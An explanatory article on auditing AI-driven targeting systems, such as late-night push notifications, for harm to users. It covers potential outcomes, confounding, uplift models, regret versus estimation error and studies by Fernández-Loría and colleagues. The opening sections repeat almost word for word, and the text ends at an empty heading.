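# Auditing AI-Driven User Targeting for Harm: What Targeting Performance Shows and How to Measure Effects

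## What a harm audit of a targeting system has to establish

A targeting system uses a model and a decision rule to choose which users of a service receive which intervention, such as a post in a feed, an advertisement, a notification or an argument from a chatbot. Companies build these systems to increase something they can count, such as clicks or purchases. A harm audit examines whether the system's choices leave users worse off, in sleep, mood, money or beliefs, than they would otherwise have been.

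An app might decide, shortly after midnight, which of its users get a push notification about something new in their feed. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models that Instagram uses to decide who should get a notification, when, and with what content. Meta trains them on click-through rate, the probability that a user taps the notification, and on other measures such as time spent.

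Lawmakers and regulators have taken an interest in minors' use of platforms at night. *Overnight notifications*, a section of law on the New York State Senate's site (2026), forbids platforms to send minors notifications about an "addictive feed" between midnight and 6 am without verifiable parental consent, starting on 25 January 2027. EU guidelines recommend that push notifications to minors be off by default, particularly in core sleep hours, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) faults TikTok for not adequately assessing how features including push notifications could harm users, and for disregarding how long minors spend on the app at night. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram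 and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) makes much the same complaint about Meta.

Suppose an auditor asks the app's engineers whether the system picks the right users and how the notification affects them. The engineers can probably answer the first question well, since the people the system notifies tap far more often than people drawn at random would. They may not be able to answer the second. A high tap rate doesn't show what the notification did, because someone who taps at half past midnight may have been lying awake with the phone in hand anyway.

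Meta encountered this difference in its commercial work. Its engineers had used a click model to filter a daily digest notification about friends' stories, and the click rate rose significantly. But Meta (2022) noticed that a large portion of the digests went to people who were already active on Instagram, many of whom would have seen the stories without the notification.

### Two outcomes for one person

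A hypothetical user, Maya, will sleep 410 minutes on a given night if the app notifies her and 440 minutes if it doesn't. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The effect of the notification on Maya's sleep that night is Y(1) − Y(0), or −30 minutes.

Nobody can observe that difference, because the app either sends the notification or it doesn't, and the other outcome never happens. Watching Maya the following night doesn't help much, since she may be more tired or have an exam in the morning. Höfler's definition, in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005), compares the two treatments for the same individual at the same time. The inability to observe both outcomes is called the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and the usual reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

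Averages are within reach even though individual effects are not. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of the individual differences over all users. The conditional average effect is the same mean among users who share the same recorded features x, such as age or past activity:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

τ(x) is the average effect on users with the same record x, so two 15-year-olds with identical records have the same value, even though one may lose an hour's sleep and the other none.

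The following invented figures show how an audit can go wrong. In this example, the app has two kinds of user, and we can see both potential outcomes for each user, which no real auditor could.

| Users | Share | Open the app after midnight: notified / not notified | Minutes of sleep: notified / not notified | Effect on sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late scrollers | 40% | 60% / 55% | 355 / 360 | −5 |
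| Early sleepers | 60% | 20% / 2% | 420 / 450 | −30 |

The average effect on sleep is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−30), or minus 20 minutes.

If a click model chooses who gets a notification, it selects users who are likely to open the app when notified, so the late scrollers get one and the early sleepers don't. The notification shortens the recipients' sleep by 5 minutes. But an analyst who compares the two groups the next morning finds that recipients slept 355 minutes and the others 450, and reports that notifications reduced sleep by 95 minutes. The other 90 minutes are the difference between late scrollers and early sleepers on any night, with or without notifications.

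This is confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated users differ in some way, other than the intervention, that also influences the outcome. It can just as easily make the app look better than it is. If the system had notified only the early sleepers, the same comparison would give 420 minutes for notified users and 360 for the rest, and the notification would seem to add an hour of sleep when it actually reduced sleep by half an hour.

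An auditor could correct for this by comparing late scrollers who got the notification with late scrollers who didn't. That works only if the data record everything that affects both targeting and sleep, and if each kind of user sometimes gets the notification and sometimes doesn't. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call these conditions unconfoundedness and overlap in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The click model in the example violates overlap because it never notifies early sleepers, so its logs can't show how a notification would affect them.

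Random assignment removes this problem. If the app flips a coin for each user to decide who is notified, the notified half and the other half will have the same proportions of late scrollers and early sleepers, apart from chance differences. The same is true of traits that nobody recorded. In the example, the notified half sleeps 394 minutes on average and the other half 414, a difference of minus 20 minutes, which is the true average effect. Making the same comparison within each group recovers the effects of minus 5 and minus 30 minutes.

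Randomisation alone makes the difference between the two group means an unbiased estimate of the average effect, with no model of how the outcome comes about. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (Li and Imai, 2024) explains this result, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923. Unbiased means right on average over all possible random assignments. The estimate from any single experiment has some error, and for a sample drawn at random from a large population, the variance of that error is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀, where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome with and without the intervention and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes.

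Even a randomised comparison assumes that one user's treatment does not change another user's outcome. This assumption can fail on a social app. If the notification wakes Maya and she messages a friend in the control group, the friend loses sleep too, and the comparison understates the harm.

### The outcome the app wants and the outcome the auditor fears

A targeting rule takes a user's recorded features and returns "send" or "don't send". Most rules compute a score and send the intervention to users whose score is above a decision threshold. The policy value of a rule is the average outcome if the app applied that rule to everyone.

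That definition does not specify which outcome to measure. The optimised outcome is what the company built the system to increase, here opening the app. The harm outcome is what the auditor worries about, here lost sleep. A rule has a separate policy value for each outcome, and changing the rule can raise one value without raising the other.

Meta's digest project shows that engineers can measure the causal effect of notifications without measuring harm. They dropped eligible notifications at random with 50 percent probability, then used the results to train an uplift model, which predicts how much an intervention changes an outcome rather than how likely a user is to click. The system sent a notification when the model's score cleared a threshold. It sent substantially fewer notifications than with the click model, and engagement did not decline. The outcome Meta estimated was whether users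 were active. Its post lists better user experience among the benefits but reports no measure of sleep or wellbeing. Because Meta randomized notifications in almost exactly the setting that concerns an auditor, the same experiment could have produced an estimate of harm if someone had collected a harm outcome from the same users.

We can check whether switching from clicks to uplift would benefit the people in the invented example by comparing the rules when each targets 40 percent of users.

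| Who gets the notification | Recipients who open the app | Extra opens per 1,000 users | Average sleep, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | none | 0 | 414 min |
| Late scrollers (click model) | 60% | 20 | 412 min |
| 40% of users at random | 36% | 51 | 406 min |
| Early sleepers only, up to 40% of all users (uplift model) | 20% | 72 | 402 min |

The click model has the best click rate and causes the fewest extra opens. The uplift model selects the people whose behaviour the notification changes, and it harms sleep the most because these are the people the notification wakes. I chose the figures to make the two outcomes conflict.

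## What a harm audit of a targeting system has to establish

A targeting system combines a model with a decision rule to choose which users receive which intervention, such as a post in a feed, an advertisement, a notification or an argument from a chatbot. Companies build these systems to increase something they can count, such as clicks or purchases. A harm audit tests whether the system's choices leave users worse off, in sleep, mood, money or beliefs, than they would otherwise have been.

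An app might decide, shortly after midnight, which users get a push notification about something new in their feed. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models of this general kind, which decide who gets a notification, when, and with what content. Meta trains them on click-through rate, the probability that a user taps the notification, and on other measures such as time spent.

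Lawmakers and regulators have begun to address when platforms notify minors. From 25 January 2027, New York's business law will forbid platforms to send minors notifications about an "addictive feed" between midnight and 6 am without verifiable parental consent, according to the New York State Senate's *Overnight notifications* (2026). EU guidelines recommend that push notifications to minors be off by default, particularly in core sleep hours, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). Regulators also expect platforms to assess harm themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faults TikTok for not adequately assessing how features including push notifications could harm users, and for disregarding how long minors spend on the app at night. Five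 months later, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) criticized Meta on similar grounds.

If an auditor asks the app's engineers whether the system picks the right users, they will probably have a good answer, since the people it notifies tap far more often than people drawn at random would. But the engineers may be unable to say what the notification does to those people. A high tap rate doesn't show this, because someone who taps at half past midnight may have been lying awake with the phone in hand anyway.

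Meta encountered this difference in its commercial work. When its engineers used a click model to filter a daily digest notification about stories, the click rate was significantly higher than without the model. But a large portion of the digests went to people who were already active on Instagram, and many of them would have seen the stories without a notification (Meta, 2022).

### Two outcomes for one person

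A hypothetical user, Maya, will sleep 410 minutes on a given night if the app notifies her and 440 minutes if it doesn't. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). The effect of the notification on Maya's sleep that night is Y(1) − Y(0), or −30 minutes.

Nobody can observe that difference, because the app either sends the notification or it doesn't, and the other outcome never happens. Watching Maya the following night does not help much, since she may be more tired or have an exam in the morning. Höfler's definition in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (2005) requires comparing two treatments for the same individual at the same time, which is impossible. This is called the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and the usual reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

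Averages are within reach even though individual effects are not. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean of the individual differences over all users. The conditional average effect is the same mean among users who share the same recorded features x, such as age or past activity:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

τ(x) is the average effect for a group of users with the same recorded characteristics. Two 15-year-olds with identical records have the same τ(x), even though one may lose an hour's sleep while the other loses none.

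Some invented figures show how an audit can go wrong. Suppose the app has two kinds of user, and that we can see both potential outcomes for each user, which no real auditor could.

| Users | Share | Open the app after midnight: notified / not notified | Minutes of sleep: notified / not notified | Effect on sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late scrollers | 40% | 60% / 55% | 355 / 360 | −5 |
| Early sleepers | 60% | 20% / 2% | 420 / 450 | −30 |

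The average effect on sleep is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × (−30), or minus 20 minutes.

When a click model chooses who gets notifications, it favours users who are likely to open the app when notified, so the late scrollers get the notification and the early sleepers don't. An analyst compares the two groups the next morning, finds that the late scrollers slept 355 minutes and the early sleepers 450, and reports that notifications reduced sleep by 95 minutes. They reduced the recipients' sleep by only 5 minutes. The late scrollers would have slept 90 minutes less than the early sleepers even without notifications.

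This is confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated users differ in something besides the intervention that also influences the outcome. It can just as easily make the app look better than it is. If the system had notified only the early sleepers, the same comparison would give 420 minutes of sleep for notified users and 360 for the others, so the notification would seem to add an hour of sleep when it actually reduces sleep by half an hour.

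Comparing late scrollers only with other late scrollers fixes this only if the data record everything that affects both targeting and sleep, and if each kind of user sometimes gets the notification and sometimes doesn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls these conditions unconfoundedness and overlap. The click model in the example violates overlap because it never notifies early sleepers, so its logs contain no information about how a notification would affect them.

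Random assignment removes the problem. If the app randomly chooses half its users to notify, the notified half and the other half will contain late scrollers and early sleepers in the same proportions, apart from chance differences. The same is true of every trait that nobody recorded. In the example, the notified half sleeps 394 minutes on average and the other half 414, and the difference of minus 20 minutes is the true average effect. Comparing the halves within each group recovers the effects of minus 5 and minus 30 minutes.

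The result goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923. As Li and Imai (2024) explain in *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning*, randomisation makes the difference between the two group means an unbiased estimate of the average effect, without requiring a model of how the outcome arises. Unbiased means that the estimate is right on average over all possible random assignments, though any single experiment will be off by some amount. For users drawn at random from a large population, the variance of the estimate is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀, where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the outcome with and without the intervention and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, so larger groups make the estimate more precise.

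Neyman's argument assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect other users' outcomes, which may not hold on a social app. If the notification wakes Maya and she messages a friend in the control group, the friend loses sleep too, and the comparison understates the harm.

### The outcome the app wants and the outcome the auditor fears

A targeting rule is a function that takes a user's recorded features and returns "send" or "don't send". Many rules compute a score for each user and send the intervention if the score is above a cutoff, called the decision threshold. The policy value of a rule is the average outcome users would have if the app applied that rule to everyone.

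That definition doesn't specify which outcome to measure. The optimised outcome is the one the company built the system to raise, here opening the app, and the harm outcome is the one the auditor worries about, here lost sleep. A rule has a separate policy value for each, and a change in one doesn't necessarily come with a change in the other.

Meta's digest project used random assignment to estimate how notifications affect whether users are active, in a setting very close to the midnight app. Engineers dropped eligible notifications at random with 50 percent probability, then used the results to train an uplift model, which predicts how much difference an intervention makes rather than how likely a click is. Sending volume fell substantially compared with the click model, and engagement did not decline. Meta's post lists better user experience among the benefits but reports no measure of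 sleep or wellbeing. The same randomization could have produced an estimate of harm if someone had collected a harm outcome from the same users.

To see whether switching from clicks to uplift would benefit the people in the invented example, we can compare the two rules with each targeting 40 percent of users.

| Who gets the notification | Recipients who open the app | Extra opens per 1,000 users | Average sleep, all users |
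|---|---|---|---|
| No one | n/a | 0 | 414 min |
| Late scrollers (click model) | 60% | 20 | 412 min |
| 40% of users at random | 36% | 51 | 406 min |
| Two-thirds of the early sleepers (uplift model) | 20% | 72 | 402 min |

The click model has the highest click rate but causes the fewest extra opens. The uplift model selects the people whose behaviour the notification changes. These are also the people the notification wakes, so this model harms sleep the most. Whether extra opens and lost sleep go together like this among real users is an empirical question, and answering it requires measuring sleep as well as opens.

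The harm outcome is also hard to measure. No database records wellbeing directly, so auditors use proxies, and Liu and colleagues warn that a convenient proxy may capture the concept badly. Minors' time on the app at night, which the Commission accused TikTok of disregarding, is a reasonable indicator. But it measures total use, including late-night scrolling that would have happened without any notifications.

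### Four claims and their comparisons

A regulator, a court or the company itself may need an audit to establish any of four things: whether harm occurs, how large it is, who bears it, and whether targeting adds to it. All four concern effects, and an effect is defined by comparing two courses of action. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Likewise, sending one midnight notification may reduce sleep compared with sending none and increase it compared with sending three. For each finding, the audit therefore has to state the comparison condition, meaning what users would have received instead.

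The natural way to test whether notifications cause harm is to compare them with no notification, but an audit has to specify which notifications are withheld and for how long. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) compared a day with notifications switched off on all of a participant's devices with a normal day, with half the participants starting in each condition. This design can measure the effect of a day without notifications, but not the effect of one message from one app. An average effect of zero also wouldn't show that the app is harmless, since losses in one group may cancel out gains in another.

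The size of the harm depends even more clearly on the alternative. New York's law lets an app hold the message and send it after 6 am. To estimate how much harm the law will prevent, an auditor should compare midnight delivery with morning delivery. The result may differ from the 20-minute difference in the example, which compares sending the notification with sending nothing.

Who bears the harm depends on τ(x), measured against the same alternative for every group, and on how often the rule picks each group. Neither a group's scores nor how badly it sleeps shows how much harm it bears. The late scrollers have the highest scores and the worst sleep, but they lose least from each notification. Similarly, a US programme assigned re-employment services to people who were predicted to stay on unemployment benefit for a long time, and Liu and colleagues report that the predicted length of stay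 was in general unrelated to how much difference the services made.

Testing whether targeting adds to the harm requires a different baseline. In *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, Imai and Li (2019) compare a rule with one that treats the same proportion of people at random. This separates the effect of choosing whom to treat from the effect of how many people are treated. By this comparison, users sleep more under the click model, averaging 412 minutes against 406 under random sending. But Imai and Li also note that when a treatment does harm on average, the best random rule is to treat no one. Against that baseline, the click model reduces average sleep by 2 minutes. Both results are true of the same system on the same night, but they would seem contradictory to a reader who did not know the baselines.

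The central problem for an auditor is that a system can choose users well without estimating how much the intervention affects any of them. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, imagine a firm that wants to send an offer to customers if it would raise their probability of buying by at least 1 percent. The firm needs to know only whether the effect on each customer reaches that threshold, so predicted effects of 2 percent and 20 percent lead to the same decision. The auditor needs to know the size of the effect, and on sleep or distress rather than purchases. A company can therefore present excellent targeting performance in good faith while the auditor still cannot tell whether a notification reduces recipients' sleep by five minutes, half an hour or not at all.

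## Why a model can choose well without estimating effects

Fernández-Loría and Provost write the decision about whom to send an offer as a simple rule. If c is the decision threshold, here the effect above which an intervention is worth sending, the best choice for a user with recorded features x is

a*(x) = 1(τ(x) > c)

where τ(x) is the conditional average effect and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A model that estimates effects puts its estimate, τ̂(x), in place of τ(x). As long as the estimate and the true effect are on the same side of c, the user gets the right treatment, however far apart the two numbers are.

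The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error:

MSE = E[(τ̂(x) − τ(x))²]

Any error, in either direction, makes this larger. Regret, which measures the cost of bad decisions, has a different formula:

Regret = E[|τ(x) − c| · 1(â(x) ≠ a*(x))]

Here â(x) is the model's choice. For users for whom the model chooses correctly, the second factor is 0, so errors in their effect estimates add no regret. For everyone else, the regret is the distance between the true effect and the threshold. The formula does not include the size of the estimation error. *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) shows that ranking models by regret is equivalent to ranking them by their average outcome, net of the cost of the intervention. A company that wants the best results therefore has reason to minimise regret, even if its effect estimates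 get worse.

### One user and three models

Suppose a notification would raise a user's chance of opening an app by 2 percentage points, and the company's threshold for sending one is 1 point. The right choice is to send it. The company could estimate this effect with any of three models. Each model's estimate would vary if the company retrained it on fresh data, so we can treat the estimate as a draw from a normal distribution.

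| Model | Centre of the estimates | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Chance of the wrong choice | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased but noisy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 31% | 0.31 |
| Confounded, biased upwards | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.00003 |
| Biased downwards, very stable | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.29 | 99% | 0.99 |

Mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. The unbiased model's squared error is therefore its variance, 4. It makes the wrong choice 31 percent of the time, when its estimate falls below 1, half a standard deviation below its average. The confounded model's estimates are 3 points too high on average, so its squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, but it almost never makes the wrong choice because the threshold is four standard deviations below its average estimate. The last model has the smallest squared error, 2.25 + 0.04 = 2.29, but almost always withholds a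 notification that the company should send. Ranking the three models by squared error therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by regret.

The confounded model did well because its bias pushed the estimate away from the threshold. If the model also overstates the effect by 3 points for a second user, whose true effect is 0, its estimates for her centre on 3 and it wrongly notifies her 98 percent of the time. In a large population split equally between these two kinds of user, the confounded model makes the wrong choice for 49 percent of people, while the unbiased model is still wrong for 31 percent.

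If the company raises the cutoff on the confounded model's scores from 1 to 4, it makes the wrong choice for only 16 percent of each group. The two groups' inflated estimates are still 2 points apart, as the true effects are, and they are less noisy than the unbiased ones. If its budget allowed it to notify only half its users, the company wouldn't need to know about the bias, because notifying the half with the higher scores would set the cutoff at 4.

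### Training for the decision

One way to use this result is to train the model on the decision instead of the effect. Suppose users fall into three groups of equal size, whose effects are 0, 1.5 and 20 points, and the model can only divide them into two segments with one estimate each. A model that minimises squared error will put the 20-point group on its own. The other two groups then share an estimate of 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so the 1.5-point group doesn't get the intervention even though it should.

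To minimise regret, the model should isolate the group with no effect. The other two groups then share an estimate of 10.75, which is badly wrong for both. The mean squared error rises from about 0.4 to about 57, but every user gets the right treatment.

A company can do this kind of training without estimating τ(x) for anyone, provided it has data from a randomised experiment. For any candidate rule, it finds the users whose random assignment happens to match what the rule would have done, and looks at how they fared. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues use this estimate of a rule's value:

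V̂ = (1/n) Σ [1(tᵢ = aᵢ) / P(T = tᵢ)] · (yᵢ − c·tᵢ)

For user i, tᵢ is 1 if the experiment gave her the intervention and 0 if it didn't, aᵢ is the rule's choice for her, and yᵢ is her outcome. The term c·tᵢ deducts the cost of treatment for each treated user. Dividing by the probability of the assignment makes up for leaving out users whose assignment didn't match the rule's choice, so if the experiment used a fair coin, each matching user counts twice. The company then searches for the rule with the highest V̂.

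*A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment* (2023) distinguishes models by whether they learn to predict outcomes, effects or the best action. If a model predicts outcomes with and without the intervention, subtracting one from the other gives the effect, but a model that predicts only effects generally can't provide the outcomes. A model that has learned only which action to choose may provide neither, so its owner may have no effect estimates to give an auditor.

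Other methods train a model to rank users by the size of the effect, which is enough for a company that wants to treat the most responsive users first. *Rank-Learner* (2026) does this with observational data, and its design makes the ranking robust to errors in its supporting models. Confounding can still bias the ranking, and the paper names unconfoundedness as an assumption that anyone applying the method has to consider.

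### Learning from confounded data

A platform's ordinary logs usually cover far more users than its experiments do, but they are confounded because the system chose whom to treat. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that decisions based on the logs may still be at least as good as those based on experiments, because estimates from a large confounded dataset can be less noisy than estimates from a small experiment.

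Comparing treated and untreated users with the same features x gives τ(x) plus some bias b(x). According to Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, what matters for ranking is how the bias varies between users. If user i has a larger effect than user j, the confounded comparison puts them in the right order, apart from noise, when

τ(xᵢ) − τ(xⱼ) > −(b(xᵢ) − b(xⱼ))

A bias that is the same for every user does not change the ranking, but one that differs between users can help or hurt it. Suppose the true effects for two users are 2 and 0. If the biases are 3 and 1, the scores are 5 and 1, and noise is less likely to swap the users than if there were no bias. If the biases are 1 and 4, the scores are 3 and 4, so the ranking is backwards, and more data will not fix it.

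An earlier paper gives formal conditions under which confounded data preserve the ranking. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, consider a trait L that the data don't record, such as a person's interest in a product. It influences who gets the intervention, how people behave without it, and how much it changes their behaviour. They assume that:

- L is the only hidden confounder, and follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around a mean that depends on x;
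- users get the intervention when L is above zero;
- the untreated outcome and the effect both rise or fall in a straight line with L, and x carries information about the effect only through L.

Let κ be the slope of the untreated outcome on L divided by the slope of the effect on L, and let p be the share of users with features x who got the intervention. If p is below one half, the confounded comparison ranks users correctly when

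κ ≤ p / (1 − 2p)

and if p is above one half, it does so when κ ≥ −p / (2p − 1).

For users who had a 10 percent chance of treatment, the first bound is 0.125. If L raises both the effect and the untreated outcome, it can raise the untreated outcome by at most an eighth as much as the effect. At 40 percent the bound is 2, and as p approaches one half the bound disappears. Ranking users from the logs of a system that rarely intervenes is therefore risky, unless the people who respond most would also do worst without the intervention, which makes κ negative.

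Fernández-Loría and Loría illustrate this with a hypothetical counsellor who offers mentoring to students at risk of dropping out. The counsellor chooses students partly on the basis of interviews that are not in any dataset, so the university's records are confounded. But if the counsellor is good at judging who will benefit, those unrecorded judgements are informative about the effect of mentoring. The university can then use its records to rank students correctly if, for example, most students got mentoring and those who benefited most were also the most likely to stay without it.

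The university can estimate p from its records, and the correlation between the scores and untreated students' outcomes gives some indication of whether κ is positive or negative. It can't check whether a single hidden trait explains the confounding. Fernández-Loría and Loría believe their result doesn't depend heavily on the normal distribution and the straight lines, but they say they have no conclusive evidence for this.

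### Predicting clicks instead of effects

Many companies predict a proxy, such as how likely someone is to click or buy, and target the people with the highest scores, without trying to estimate effects. Some of those people would have clicked or bought anyway, but Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) argue in *Causal Classification* that for some applications a company might still make good decisions this way, even without any data on how people behave when they get the intervention.

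Targeting people by their predicted outcomes can work if people with higher predicted outcomes also tend to have larger effects, outcomes are easier to predict than effects, and the company uses the scores only to rank people.

Fernández-Loría and Loría explain why outcomes and effects might go together by imagining someone who wants to push a friend into a swimming pool and has one attempt. The best target is whoever is standing nearest the edge. In their model, a person acts if her inclination to act, U, is above zero, and the intervention adds a fixed push δ to it. The intervention therefore changes the behaviour of people whose U is between −δ and 0. If U follows a logistic distribution around a mean that depends on x, and δ is 0.5, the model gives these effects:

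| Chance of acting without the intervention | Chance with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 15.5% | 5.5 points |
| 44% | 56% | 12.4 points |
| 60% | 71% | 11.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 3.7 points |

Effects rise with the baseline chance up to about 44 percent and then fall. Ranking people by their baseline chance therefore works if everyone is below that peak, which is plausible for purchases that only a few percent of people make. In general, the condition is that nobody's baseline chance exceeds (1 − m)/2, where m is the largest effect anyone could have. If m is 10 percentage points, the limit is 45 percent.

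Even when some people are past the peak, the scores may still separate large effects from small ones. In a population whose baseline chances run from 0 to 60 percent, everyone above 28 percent has an effect of more than 11 points. A company can use the scores to select that whole group for treatment, but not to find the few most responsive people.

The assumption that every user gets an equal push is strong, and it fails for the midnight app. Early sleepers rarely open the app unprompted, yet the notification changes their behaviour most because it pushes them much harder.

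Fernández-Loría and Loría see a similar problem in customer retention. Companies often send offers to the customers most likely to leave, but discounts tend to appeal more to customers already inclined to stay. Fernández-Loría and Loría also warn that ranking by the baseline could backfire if the intervention harms most people and greatly benefits a few.

Outcomes are often much easier to predict than effects. In an example from *Causal Scoring*, people who are twice as interested in buying a car are twice as likely to book a dealership visit without seeing an advertisement (20 percent versus 10 percent). The advertisement also raises their chance of booking by twice as much (2 percentage points versus 1).

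Suppose a company observes 1,000 people at each level of interest. If nobody sees the advertisement, the 10-point difference in booking rates is about six times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. To compare the advertisement's effects, the company shows it to a random half of each group. The effects differ by only 1 point, and the standard error of the estimated difference is about 3.2 points. The company would need roughly 400 times as many people to detect this difference as clearly as the difference in booking rates.

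A proxy can therefore beat an effect estimate even if it lines up imperfectly with the true effects. Fernández-Loría and Loría compare two estimates whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. Across users, the true effects have a standard deviation of 1/λ and the true proxy values have a standard deviation of λ, so a larger λ means a clearer proxy and a fainter effect. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of true values, the estimated proxy tracks the true effects more closely than the estimated effects do when

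λρ > 1

With λ = 2, any correlation above 0.5 is enough. This fits a result from the advertising platform Criteo, where a model that predicted purchase rates ranked people by effect better than models trained to estimate the effect.

A company that uses a proxy only to rank people doesn't have to interpret the proxy's size. A 20 percent chance of clicking is not an effect of 20 percentage points, so it can't be meaningfully compared with an effect threshold of 1 point. But a company with the budget for 1,000 messages can still send them to the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The scores would be the same even if the messages had no effect on anyone who received them.

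### Telling helpful bias from harmful bias

McFowland (2022), in *Commentary on “Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation”*, accepts that making decisions and estimating effects are different tasks but doubts that companies can reliably exploit the difference. Bias can move an estimate further from the threshold on the correct side or across it to the wrong side, and in practice a company generally can't determine which is happening. In the single-user example, a company that has only its logs sees an estimate near 5 or near 0.5 and can't tell from those logs that the true effect is 2.

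McFowland suggests that this may be why people often prefer a smaller, unconfounded dataset. Estimates from such a dataset get closer to the truth as the data grow, whereas a confounded model's estimates can become more precise but remain wrong.

The formal conditions for ranking partly answer McFowland's objection, because they give people specific assumptions to debate instead of a vague hope that the bias will help. But Fernández-Loría and Loría acknowledge that the assumptions behind their framework cannot be tested directly without experimental data, so I think the objection still holds for a company that has only logs. It is weaker for a company that can run a modest experiment, because checking whether high scorers respond more than low scorers on average takes far less data than estimating an effect for every kind of user.

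*Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, by Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, is more critical of targeting by prediction. It argues that such rules rest on causal assumptions, whether or not anyone states them. It describes models built without causal reasoning as heuristics that may perform well in some cases and may be defensible for low-stakes tasks such as music recommendations and marketing offers. Where decisions directly affect safety or health, it considers a causal approach generally mandatory. Whether a midnight notification is low-stakes or a health concern depends partly on how much sleep people lose because of it, which a click model can't determine.

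McFowland also points out that a threshold can turn a tiny difference between people into a complete difference in treatment. Suppose an algorithm advertises a high-interest loan to anyone with a better than 50 percent chance of responding strongly enough to be worth the cost. Two groups have the same features except that one belongs to a disadvantaged minority. If the minority group's chance is slightly above 50 percent and the other group's is slightly below, the algorithm shows the advertisement to everyone in the minority group and nobody in the other. Better estimates wouldn't prevent this, because it happens even if the algorithm's estimates of both probabilities are exactly right.

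Eckles (2022), in another commentary on the same paper, asks how much the difference between decisions and estimates matters in practice. That depends on how close the true effects are to the threshold. Even large errors rarely change a decision if most effects are far from it. If many are close, small errors can cause mistakes, and a company gains less from only needing to know which side of the threshold each effect is on. However, each of those mistakes loses little. For a user whose true effect is 1.1 points, the noisy unbiased model in the example chooses wrongly 48 percent of the time, but each wrong choice loses only 0.1 points.

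Eckles also makes a point more relevant to audits, that people often use one estimate for several purposes, such as testing a theory, deciding whether to expand a programme, and combining results with those of other studies years later. An error that is harmless for one purpose may matter for another. Suppose 20 independent studies estimate the 2-point effect. If each is unbiased with a standard deviation of 2, their average will typically be within half a point of the truth. If each has the confounded model's bias, their average will be very close to 5. The confounded model is therefore useless for measuring the effect, even though it was better for deciding whether to notify one user.

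### Attaching effects to scores

Fernández-Loría and Provost say that evaluating decisions requires estimates of effects, even when making them doesn't. This is because the formula for regret includes the effect, τ(x). A company can therefore choose whom to target using click scores alone, but it needs effect estimates to learn how much its choices achieved.

Evaluating a targeting rule is easier than estimating the effect on each kind of user, because it requires only average effects over the groups the rule selects. The company could withhold the notification at random from some of the users its model picks and compare them with the rest. To evaluate a ranking, it could repeat the comparison for users in the top tenth of scores, the top fifth and so on. A common summary, the area under the uplift curve, combines the average effects in these groups into one number.

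The same experimental data can also improve the scores. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues call this causal post-processing, and their simplest version assumes that the scores already rank people correctly. It sorts users into bins by score, measures the average effect in each bin by comparing treated with untreated users, and fits a straight line:

estimated effect = α₀ + α₁ × score

If users with an average score of 10 percent gain 1 point and those with an average score of 30 percent gain 3 points, the line converts a score of 20 percent into an effect of 2 points. This method needs little data because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't correct a wrong ranking.

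In the midnight app, the late scrollers have higher click scores but smaller effects. The fitted line would therefore slope downwards, which would at least show that the click model had ranked the two groups in the wrong order of effect size.

With more experimental data, a company can correct the scores separately for different kinds of user. To get accurate effect sizes, it subtracts from each score the amount by which the group's average score exceeds its measured average effect. To make good decisions, it looks for the best cutoff within each group, and to get a good ranking, it moves whole groups up or down the list. A more flexible approach is to use the original score as an additional feature in a new model of effects. Fernández-Loría and colleagues report that these two approaches give the most accurate estimates when experimental data are plentiful, and that the straight-line method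 is preferable when data are scarce.

All of these methods can convert a score into an estimated effect only for the outcome the experiment measured, so a line fitted to app opens does not estimate lost sleep.

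## Trials that compare ways of choosing whom to target

A company can compare several targeting rules using data from one randomised experiment, by building the rules on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. Researchers have done this for advertising, music streaming, student aid, customer retention and social programmes. Targeting people by predicted outcomes sometimes works better than targeting them by predicted effects, but it sometimes does worse than choosing people at random.

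### Advertisements and playlists

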